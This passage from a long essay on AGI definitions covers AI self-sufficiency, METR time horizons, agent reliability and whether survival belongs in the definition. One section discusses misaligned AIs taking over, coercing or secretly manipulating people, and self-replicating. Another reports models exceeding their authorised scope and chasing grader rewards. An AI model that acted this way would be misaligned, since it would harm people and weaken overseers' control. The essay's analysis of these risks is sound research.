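She thinks this dependence is an advantage in a forecasting target. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate, because they could then produce faster and more cheaply. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. This is not a heavily regulated consumer industry, its companies are keen to adopt new technology, and by then they will already have installed earlier AI systems.

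Someone who expects automation to take decades, as Kapoor and Narayanan do for the economy as a whole, would give a much later date. The two forecasts would reflect a real disagreement about the future, whereas people who disagree about when AI will match humans at "virtually all cognitive tasks" may only be interpreting the phrase differently.

Cotra's milestone is hard to check because nobody can remove all the humans to see what happens. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and it isn't clear whether anything could replace the few people who remain.

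### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. On this forecast, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI population could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate for Asterisk magazine when AI could continue without humans. Lee puts the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

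Lee's doubts come from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunches, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The hardware already worked, and the company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but predicting how long the remaining cases would take proved very hard.

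Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because the software that controls them isn't good enough. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its cuts. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week, the robot isn't worth buying, however good its software is.

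They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could rediscover the rest by experiment. But the AIs would have limited time for experiments, because they would need to get the factories working before their existing chips wore out. A large stock of spare chips would make the milestone easier to reach.

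Lee's best argument is that a robot bolted to a factory floor, with a person to bring it parts, is usually cheaper than a humanoid robot that can fetch the parts itself. He therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire somebody for the rest. If he is right, AI might still depend on people even after machines could do every task, because nobody had a commercial reason to automate the last few. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks. She points out that AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, by training on very broad material, and she thinks physical tasks will follow a similar pattern.

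She also doesn't think the machines have to be humanoid. A superintelligent system might direct people and robots in lab research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to continue without humans, but thinks it might need a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He says aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

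### How many robots?

Factory output alone does not rule out Cotra's forecast. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Output was doubling every six months, but the starting number was too small for the trend to be reliable.

The scarcest components are high-precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about three million planetary gearboxes, one type of reducer, each year. A typical humanoid needs six, so current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry used any.

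Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can by then do most manual work. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they don't count any speedup from robots building robots.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Factories making 10 million robots a year would take three years to replace 30 million people one for one, provided the robots lasted that long. If each robot lasted only a week, the same factories would keep fewer than 200,000 in service. Poor durability, the problem Lee raises, is therefore more serious than a shortage of factories. The calculation also depends on useful robots arriving soon, which Denain and Rivière assume only for the sake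 of their scenario.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), Cotra wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, because her January predictions were already starting to come true. Faster AI progress supports her view about software, but it doesn't make robot parts such as elbow motors more durable.

Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would settle their disagreement. If the number of humanoid robots rose quickly, Lee would take it as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots had clumsy hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them. Cotra would predict later dates if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if automation stopped spreading through the chip and power industries.

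### Weaker versions

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Self-Sustaining AI", which must keep itself running. Their definition doesn't say that it must do so without people, so a program that earned or stole money and used it to rent computers might qualify even if human engineers kept the power on. They list Self-Sustaining AI alongside other strategically important kinds of AI, such as one that could cause a pandemic and one that could conduct all AI research by itself.

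The UK AI Security Institute has reported that AI models' success rate on components of self-replication in controlled settings rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. Copying software from one computer to another is a small part of the self-sufficiency Cotra describes, because people still build the computers and supply their electricity.

In *Toward a Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every, proposes that AGI arrives when it makes economic sense to keep an AI agent running continuously. He compares AI to a child who gradually tolerates longer separations from its parents. He wrote that in mid-2025, programming and research agents could work for 5 to 20 minutes at a stretch.

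He likes the definition because anybody can observe whether people leave their agents on. He thinks people will leave an agent on only when it can learn from experience, manage its memory, set and pursue useful goals, contact its user when necessary, and be trusted not to cause harm. He deliberately gives no technical criteria for these abilities, and expects that agents people leave on will have all of them to some extent.

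But whether it makes economic sense to keep an agent running also depends on prices. Suppose an agent costs $2 an hour to run and produces work worth $3 an hour during an eight-hour office day and $1 an hour at other times. Its owner gains $8 during the office day but would lose $16 by running it for the other sixteen hours, so they switch it off. If the running cost falls to 50 cents an hour, leaving the agent on all the time becomes profitable, even though its abilities haven't changed. A price rise would reverse the decision, so the threshold isn't "irreversible", contrary to Shipper's claim.

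One reader commented that servers and fridges are always on too. Shipper could answer that a fridge isn't an agent, but then the definition depends as much on the meaning of "agent" as on running continuously. The reader also suggested that a truly intelligent agent should know when it has reached its limits and needs human input, which is almost the opposite of self-sufficiency.

| Proposal | What has to continue | What people may still provide |
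|---|---|---|
| Buterin's AGI | Civilisation | A robot body at the start |
| Cotra's self-sufficient population | A growing number of AIs and the industry behind them | Only what they built before they died |
| Self-Sustaining AI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The system's own operation | Anything it can buy or take |
| Every's AGI | An agent worth leaving on | Computers, electricity and the money to pay for them |

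### A population instead of a mind

No single human could pass Cotra's test. A skilled person might live alone on an island for decades but could not have children there, or make antibiotics or a new saw. Humanity keeps going because people specialise and rely on one another. If we defined AGI as self-sufficiency and applied the same standard to people, no individual would have general intelligence.

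A population can also be self-sufficient without any generally intelligent members. Some AIs might know only about mining and others only about chips, just as no one person knows how to run an entire economy. Cotra expects broad abilities to be necessary in practice, because a machine society would keep facing tasks that nobody had prepared it for. Her definition does not depend on this prediction being right.

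How much intelligence a population needs to sustain itself depends on its hardware. Bacteria have reproduced for billions of years because their machinery is simple to copy and uses common materials. AI systems that run on today's chips would need an enormous range of skills just to replace those chips. If people invented a computer that could grow from sunlight and sand, much less capable systems could sustain themselves on it, so AI would be closer to self-sufficiency without being any more intelligent.

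These objections count against defining AGI by self-sufficiency, but Cotra offers self-sufficiency as a separate milestone, which she chose because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. The objections apply more directly to Buterin, who does use the word AGI. He could reply that running a civilisation takes more than copying oneself, so a population of bacteria would not qualify. But someone would then have to decide which parts of civilisation the AI must preserve.

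### A late warning

Cotra links self-sufficiency to the danger that misaligned AIs, meaning systems whose goals conflict with people's, might kill everybody. AIs that did this while they still needed people to run power stations would soon stop working, so they would have to become self-sufficient first to keep running.

This reasoning covers only AIs that aim to keep running and correctly judge whether they can do so without humans. A system with some other goal might accept its own end, and one that overestimated what its robots could do might cause its own end by mistake. Without a self-sufficient AI population, one route to extinction is much less likely, but extinction is still possible.

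Cotra also concedes that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Human dictators similarly depend on farmers and electricians, whom they can threaten or pay. AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. Cotra therefore warns developers not to wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before taking precautions, because that could be too late.

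She still finds the milestone useful for thinking about nearer-term dangers. If a model tried to seize power this year, it would try to depend less on people, and developers could watch for steps in that direction.

In her conversation with Lee, she calls full self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and suggests that weaker milestones will probably be more relevant to policymakers. One such milestone could be based on how many people an AI population needs and how much expertise they must have. Lee thinks an AI could direct a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people accepted the arrangement. He doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, because the work is spread across so many places. For example, if the AIs need material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

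Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether AIs would need a million people to sustain them or a thousand, because if they needed only a thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, from power stations to chip factories, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track how the number of essential people changes over time.

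## Does broad capability bring reliability and persistence?

AI systems that ran power stations and chip factories with only a few human helpers would have to do long, varied jobs dependably for years. A supporter of the breadth position might expect AI to gain this ability simply by getting better at more tasks. If that is right, a definition of AGI needs no separate condition for reliability or persistence (the ability to keep working well over a long period), because any system with enough breadth would meet it. Otherwise, a system could qualify as AGI by breadth alone and still be useless for any job that takes a month. Researchers can investigate this by measuring how success rates change as tasks get longer and checking whether a system gets the same result when it repeats a task.

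### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task the model would be expected to complete half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them. It runs an AI agent about six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 80 per cent.

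A time horizon therefore measures difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work alone for two hours, because agents usually finish several times faster than the expert. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

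| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The figures for Sonnet and Opus come from METR's original set of tasks, while those for Mythos Preview come from a larger set. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set, and most of the new results fell within the old margins of error.

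All three models have a much shorter horizon at an 80 per cent success rate than at 50 per cent, and for Opus 4.5 it is less than a tenth as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 80 per cent horizon was typically four to six times shorter. It concluded that models which sometimes succeed at difficult tasks cannot reliably do tasks of moderate length.

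METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. But most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model solves nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the few longest ones, and a couple of faulty tasks could change the estimate by many hours.

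METR published a new set in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

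### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where h is the 50 per cent horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a one in four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole.

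The formula gives a horizon for any success rate p:

$$t_p = h \log_2(1/p)$$

If h is an agent's 50 per cent horizon, its 80 per cent horizon is 0.32h and its 99 per cent horizon is about 0.0145h. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours could therefore complete only tasks of up to about 14 minutes with 99 per cent reliability. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability, divides the horizon by about ten.

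Ord found that the formula fitted METR's data from early 2025 about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, close to the measured 15. It fits Opus 4.5 badly, predicting 93 minutes when METR measured 27. For 27-minute tasks, the formula gives a failure rate of 6 per cent instead of 20.

Assuming a constant failure rate overestimates Opus 4.5's success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. For a task of about 19 hours, four times Opus 4.5's horizon, a constant rate gives a 6 per cent chance of success, while the curve implied by METR's two figures gives 31 per cent.

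The two curves differ even more at high reliability. At 99 per cent, Opus 4.5's extrapolated horizon is about four minutes under the constant rate and about seven seconds under METR's curve. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Without that measurement, it is harder to settle whether breadth brings reliability, since 80 per cent is a low standard for most jobs, such as filling prescriptions.

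### What the misfit shows

One possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the early decisions are the risky ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord drawing this conclusion in February 2026 and withdrawing his earlier hypothesis. If this is right, an agent that got through the first hour would be fairly likely to keep working for the rest of the day.

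But the same pattern can appear when the failure rate is constant within each task, as Ord himself noted in a 2025 footnote. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 8 hours on the half of the tasks that suit it and 30 minutes on the rest.

| Length of task | Success on suitable tasks | Success on unsuitable tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% |
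| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

If the agent had the same constant failure rate on every task, its success rate would fall from 58 per cent at one hour to 34 per cent at two hours. The average falls only to 45 per cent. Nearly all the agent's successes on longer tasks come from the suitable half, so a reader who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent gets steadier as it works.

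Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type could come from a mixture of constant failure rates if its 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5. The failure rate within each task could even be rising. More data of the same kind, however accurate, cannot resolve this ambiguity.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, a system is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task once. In the invented example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 84 per cent of the time on suitable tasks and 6 per cent on unsuitable ones, which gives the same 45 per cent average as a single two-hour run. Pairs of one-hour runs should succeed less often than single two-hour runs if the failure rate falls during a task, and more often if it rises.

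Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older records, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for the five leading models. In the newer records, it pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

This is a weak basis for saying that agents get worse as they go on. Zhao's paper is an unreviewed preprint, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records, including that runs of the same task don't fail together for an outside reason such as a faulty server. Even if the rise is real, it may be because errors accumulate or because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI. The result does weaken the more optimistic reading, though, because nobody can infer from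 the time-horizon curves alone that agents become more reliable as they go on.

### Failing the same tasks every time

In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5's failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been like a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64.

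In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. According to Zhao, they found that 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. An agent's 80 per cent horizon is therefore low largely because it nearly always fails some short tasks.

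This supports the breadth position, because a task that an agent fails every time is a missing ability, which is what a breadth test counts. If developers added the missing abilities, the 80 per cent horizon would rise even if the agent became no steadier. But an employer who can't tell in advance which tasks the agent will always fail has much the same problem as one whose agent fails at random.

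The 80 per cent horizon is also a rough number. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily with length. Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes falls in this 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in its success rate could change the horizon a lot. Zhao reports that when Jonas Moss allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, the 80 per cent horizon changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether it described a typical task or the whole mixture of tasks.

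Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 per cent horizon every 207 days, a difference within the margin of error. Newer models were therefore becoming more reliable on tasks of any given length as quickly as they were becoming able to attempt longer ones. METR expects the same trend at higher levels of reliability but has not measured it.

If METR is right, reliability follows capability after a delay. On Ord's formula, the 99 per cent horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50 per cent horizon does. This delay was about four years when horizons doubled every seven months, and would be a little under two years at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. These estimates are rough because the formula fits recent models poorly. On METR's own curve for Opus 4.5, the delay would be more than ten doublings.

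In the data that Ord examined, people succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have about a 6 per cent chance of success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI systems at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also warned that the human figures combine people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern, just as mixing suitable and unsuitable tasks does for an AI.

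### Real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, but most jobs are messier. Researchers have recently begun to test models on work that companies need done, to see whether success on self-contained tasks carries over.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains, but the October rates are still far below what METR's tests would suggest for models that can finish a week's work half the time.

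The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, which also mentions that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An agent that stopped and reported a problem would be easier to use than one that handed over faulty work as complete, even if both succeeded equally often.

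In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these company figures with time-horizon forecasts. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's results would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

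Some of this gap comes from the clock. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows it well might do the same task up to ten times faster. A task that METR would count as two hours might therefore count as twelve minutes inside a company. That still leaves a factor of three or four. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, and he compares the company data with extrapolated horizons, which may themselves be too high. (He gives Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours, which is longer than METR's 3 hours 6 minutes.)

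METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but this is much harder when a good answer is difficult to define or takes months to confirm.

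Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Leading on a broad range of tests was therefore not enough to produce acceptable work in one small organisation.

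A supporter of the breadth position can again reply that these are failures of breadth, since a complete list of tasks would include judgement and planning. This is fair, but the supporter is then claiming only that doing well on some future, much better test would bring reliability, not that doing well on today's broad tests does.

### What reliability includes

A success rate is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on fields where failures can kill people and divides reliability into four properties.

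| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system behave in the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions? |
| Robustness | When conditions change, does its performance decline gradually or collapse? |
| Predictability | Can it recognise when it is likely to fail? |
| Safety | How severe are the consequences when it does fail? |

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in reliability. Suppose each gets 90 out of 100 invoices right. The first leaves the other ten blank and marks them for a person to check, while the second pays them to the wrong accounts. Both score 90 per cent on a breadth test that counts correct invoices, but most firms would employ only the first. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends testing reliability separately because improving capability "does not automatically improve reliability".

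*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two requirements for systems that act on the world or keep memories. They must be able to recover from failures, and people must be able to control them. The paper points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average can be very misleading. It also recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, because an agent may delete somebody's files on the way to the right result.

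Companies have started to publish some figures on consistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. Its average score on a single attempt could be from 62.5 per cent, if it always got the same questions wrong, to about 91 per cent, if its mistakes were random. A firm could catch many random mistakes by running the model several times and comparing the answers, but this would not catch mistakes the model makes every time.

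### Running a business

Running a shop is a good test of persistence because no single step is difficult. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine, where it has to raise and manage money over a long period. The steps depend on one another, unlike METR's thousand maths problems, because money the model wastes in March is not there to buy stock in April. Backlund and Petersson made each step easy so that a poor result would reflect a lack of what they call long-term coherence.

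In tests of models from early 2025, performance often deteriorated over long runs. The result is weak evidence about what current models can do, but it shows that a model can have every skill a job requires and still do the whole job badly.

Simple jobs can be hard to sustain. Suppose an agent running a business has a 1 in 200 chance each day of making a mistake that eventually ruins it. The agent will get through a week 97 per cent of the time, but through a year only 16 per cent of the time. A second agent that makes just as many mistakes, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, will get through the year 83 per cent of the time. A short test might give the two agents nearly equal scores, because the ability to recover matters much less over a week.

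*Agent Bazaar* (2026) tests whether markets stay stable when language models do the trading. In one simulation, firms run by models undercut one another's prices until the market collapses. In another, a single dishonest seller uses many false identities to fill the market with fraudulent offers. Larger models did not reliably do better, and results for the leading models varied widely with market conditions. Instructing the models to reflect on these dangers helped, but the improvement was fragile under harder conditions. The best result came from a small model, with nine billion parameters, that the researchers had trained specifically for these markets. It scored 0.79 on their measure, higher than every leading model they tested.

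This is the clearest evidence here that general capability doesn't bring stability, but it has limits. The small model was trained for this very test, so its success shows that people can train this ability separately, but large models might also acquire it with training. The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones, and a market can collapse even when each firm in it behaves sensibly.

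### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some real projects suggest that persistence is rising quickly. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described how AI had ported Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, by rewriting it to work in a different form. The port came to 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days with one engineer in charge.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take almost 19 days, so the engineer cannot have checked it all by eye during the project. The system had to keep half a million lines consistent, mostly without human review. A model that lost track of its work after an hour could not have done this, even if it wrote each page of code perfectly.

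A port is an unusually favourable job, though, because the old program already specifies what the new one should do, and a team can run both and compare the results. A team can also divide the work among many agents and redo any part that fails a check, so the project did not depend on any one agent staying on task for 11 days. An engineer who intervenes only a few times a day may still contribute a great deal if the interventions come at the right moments. The port is good evidence that a system made up of models, checks and one expert can sustain a very large project, but weaker evidence about what the models would do in a job with no old version to compare with.

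As on ARC-AGI-3, some of the success may come from the harness. Supporters of the breadth position can accept this if they count the harness as part of the system, but they then have to test the breadth of the model and harness together.

### A capable model held back

More capable models may also be harder to keep within limits. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, an agent asked to repair one program might also change others without permission.

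OpenAI did not hold the model back for a lack of ability. If the report is right, the model had a weakness that no score for completed tasks would reveal. The weakness might even have raised its score, since an agent that ignores restrictions has more ways to finish a task. Persistence could make this worse, because an agent that keeps trying until it gets around a restriction does more harm than one that gives up.

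The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He describes it as extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. He says it often does more than it was asked to, and suspects it aims at whatever an automatic grader would reward. This is one writer's opinion, based partly on other users' reactions. But if he is right about the cause, training a model to score well on many tasks could itself make it less dependable.

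### Results that would settle the question

Capability and reliability have risen together on tasks that a computer can check. This gives some support to the breadth position, but it doesn't prove that capability brings reliability. Developers want agents that can work for a long time, so both may be rising because companies pay to train for both.

If breadth is enough to bring reliability and persistence, a model that gains new abilities without special training for long jobs should also become steadier at jobs it could already do. It should fail less often over repeated runs, recover from more of its mistakes and manage a simulated shop for longer, including in kinds of business its developers had not prepared it for. Models that score higher for breadth should also be more reliable, with few exceptions. If this pattern continued up to success rates of 99 per cent or more, it would be reasonable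 to drop reliability as a separate condition.

The breadth position would be weaker if researchers kept finding models with nearly the same breadth but very different records over long runs, as Reynolds predicts. It would also be weaker if each improvement in reliability needed its own training, as in *Agent Bazaar*, or if weaknesses persisted despite repeated attempts to repair them, as they have in Go programs. Even if breadth and reliability usually go together, a few exceptions would be enough to make a separate condition useful.

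Zhao proposes an experiment to test whether agents fail at long tasks because their mistakes accumulate or because the tasks themselves are harder. Researchers would give an agent the same task at several lengths, such as the first quarter of a project, the first half and then the whole, and run each version many times. If the agent's failure rate rose as the project went on, accumulating mistakes would probably be the cause. If the rate stayed constant, the cause would be mainly the tasks themselves. Researchers could also insert a mistake on purpose and see whether the agent noticed it.

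Even an agent that passed all these tests might be unable to keep itself running. METR supplies the computers for its tests, and OpenAI's researchers pay for the agents they use, at a median cost of $2,400 a day in October 2026. The simulated vending machine business comes closer to testing viability because the model has to manage its money, but the business could go bankrupt without affecting the model. The UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests deal more directly with survival.

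## Does the ability to survive belong in the definition?

An AI agent could do its job reliably for years and still have no means of keeping itself running. Supporters of the viability criterion don't count such an agent as AGI. They may mean that survival is part of intelligence, or only that people should measure survival as well as intelligence, which is a much easier claim to defend.

### Six test cases

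The ability to survive would be a necessary condition for AGI if nothing could be generally intelligent without it, and a sufficient condition if everything that had it were generally intelligent. We can test both claims against familiar cases.

| System | Generally intelligent? | Keeps itself going? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | No | Yes, by repairing and copying itself |
| Thermostat | No | No |
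| Brilliant patient on life support | Yes | No |
| Chess engine | No | No |
| Firm | Through its staff | Often, for decades |
| Frontier AI model | Disputed | No |

The ability to survive isn't sufficient for general intelligence. A bacterium finds food, repairs damage and divides, and its descendants may last for billions of years, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

A thermostat works equally well in a cold room, so it isn't protecting itself when it turns on the heating. If someone fitted it with a battery that fails below 5 degrees, turning on the heating would also keep the thermostat running. It would then be slightly closer to viability, even though its program hadn't changed. A chess engine could also come closer if its owner added a script that entered it in online tournaments and paid for its server with the prize money, but it would still be a narrow system.

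General intelligence doesn't require the ability to survive unaided. Imagine a mathematician whom an illness has left paralysed except for her eyes, which she uses to dictate proofs. A ventilator, a feeding tube and several nurses keep her alive, and she could do nothing if the power failed. Few people would say that she lost her general intelligence when she went on the ventilator.

A supporter of the viability position could reply that the patient can still act to protect herself by asking a nurse for help. But a language model with an email account can ask for help too. The supporter could instead count the hospital as part of the system that survives, but then the model's operator should count as part of the model's system. Either reply makes the condition so easy to meet that it no longer excludes frontier models. The supporter could also reply that the patient's own brain still regulates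 her heartbeat and temperature, but her proofs would be just as good if a machine regulated them instead.

Taken strictly, the viability condition requires indefinite survival, which excludes healthy people as well. A supporter could require survival only for a certain period, but someone would have to choose the period, much as supporters of breadth have to choose tasks. A supporter could also apply the condition to whole species, but then bacteria would rank above people because they have survived for much longer.

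Firms are the hardest case for distinguishing survival from ability, but even in firms the two vary separately. A hundred-year-old insurance company has outlived its founders and can do more than any one person, so it may be reasonable to call it generally intelligent. But its abilities come from its staff, and if all the skilled employees resigned, the company might still last for years on the rent from its buildings. A new firm full of brilliant people can also go bankrupt within months.

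### A skill and a situation

These cases are evidence against treating the ability to survive as part of intelligence, but not against measuring it. A hospital monitors the mathematician's blood oxygen because her reasoning would fail without it, even though blood oxygen is not a kind of reasoning.

A system survives partly through ability in the ordinary sense, such as the skill to notice that a disk is about to fail, budget for electricity or prepare for a flood. An evaluator could test these skills by measuring how long a model can keep a simulated data centre running. The mathematician might do very well on this test from her bed.

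The test leaves out her situation, such as whether anybody has connected her to the hospital's real generator. A model's situation includes its money, machines and permissions, which people can change quickly. A breadth definition can therefore include the skill of surviving as one more task. It is hard to see why a system's situation should affect whether it is intelligent, though it matters a great deal for predicting what the system will do next.

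### Has intelligence helped any species to last?

General intelligence may not be good for survival. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that nobody has established its value over evolutionary time. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts, because other common measures, such as technology, favour intelligent species from the start.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, and cyanobacteria for around 3 billion. The evidence on whether larger brains help animals survive is mixed, and the same trait can help an individual while endangering its species. Bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild, but larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

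Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 per cent of species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left empty.

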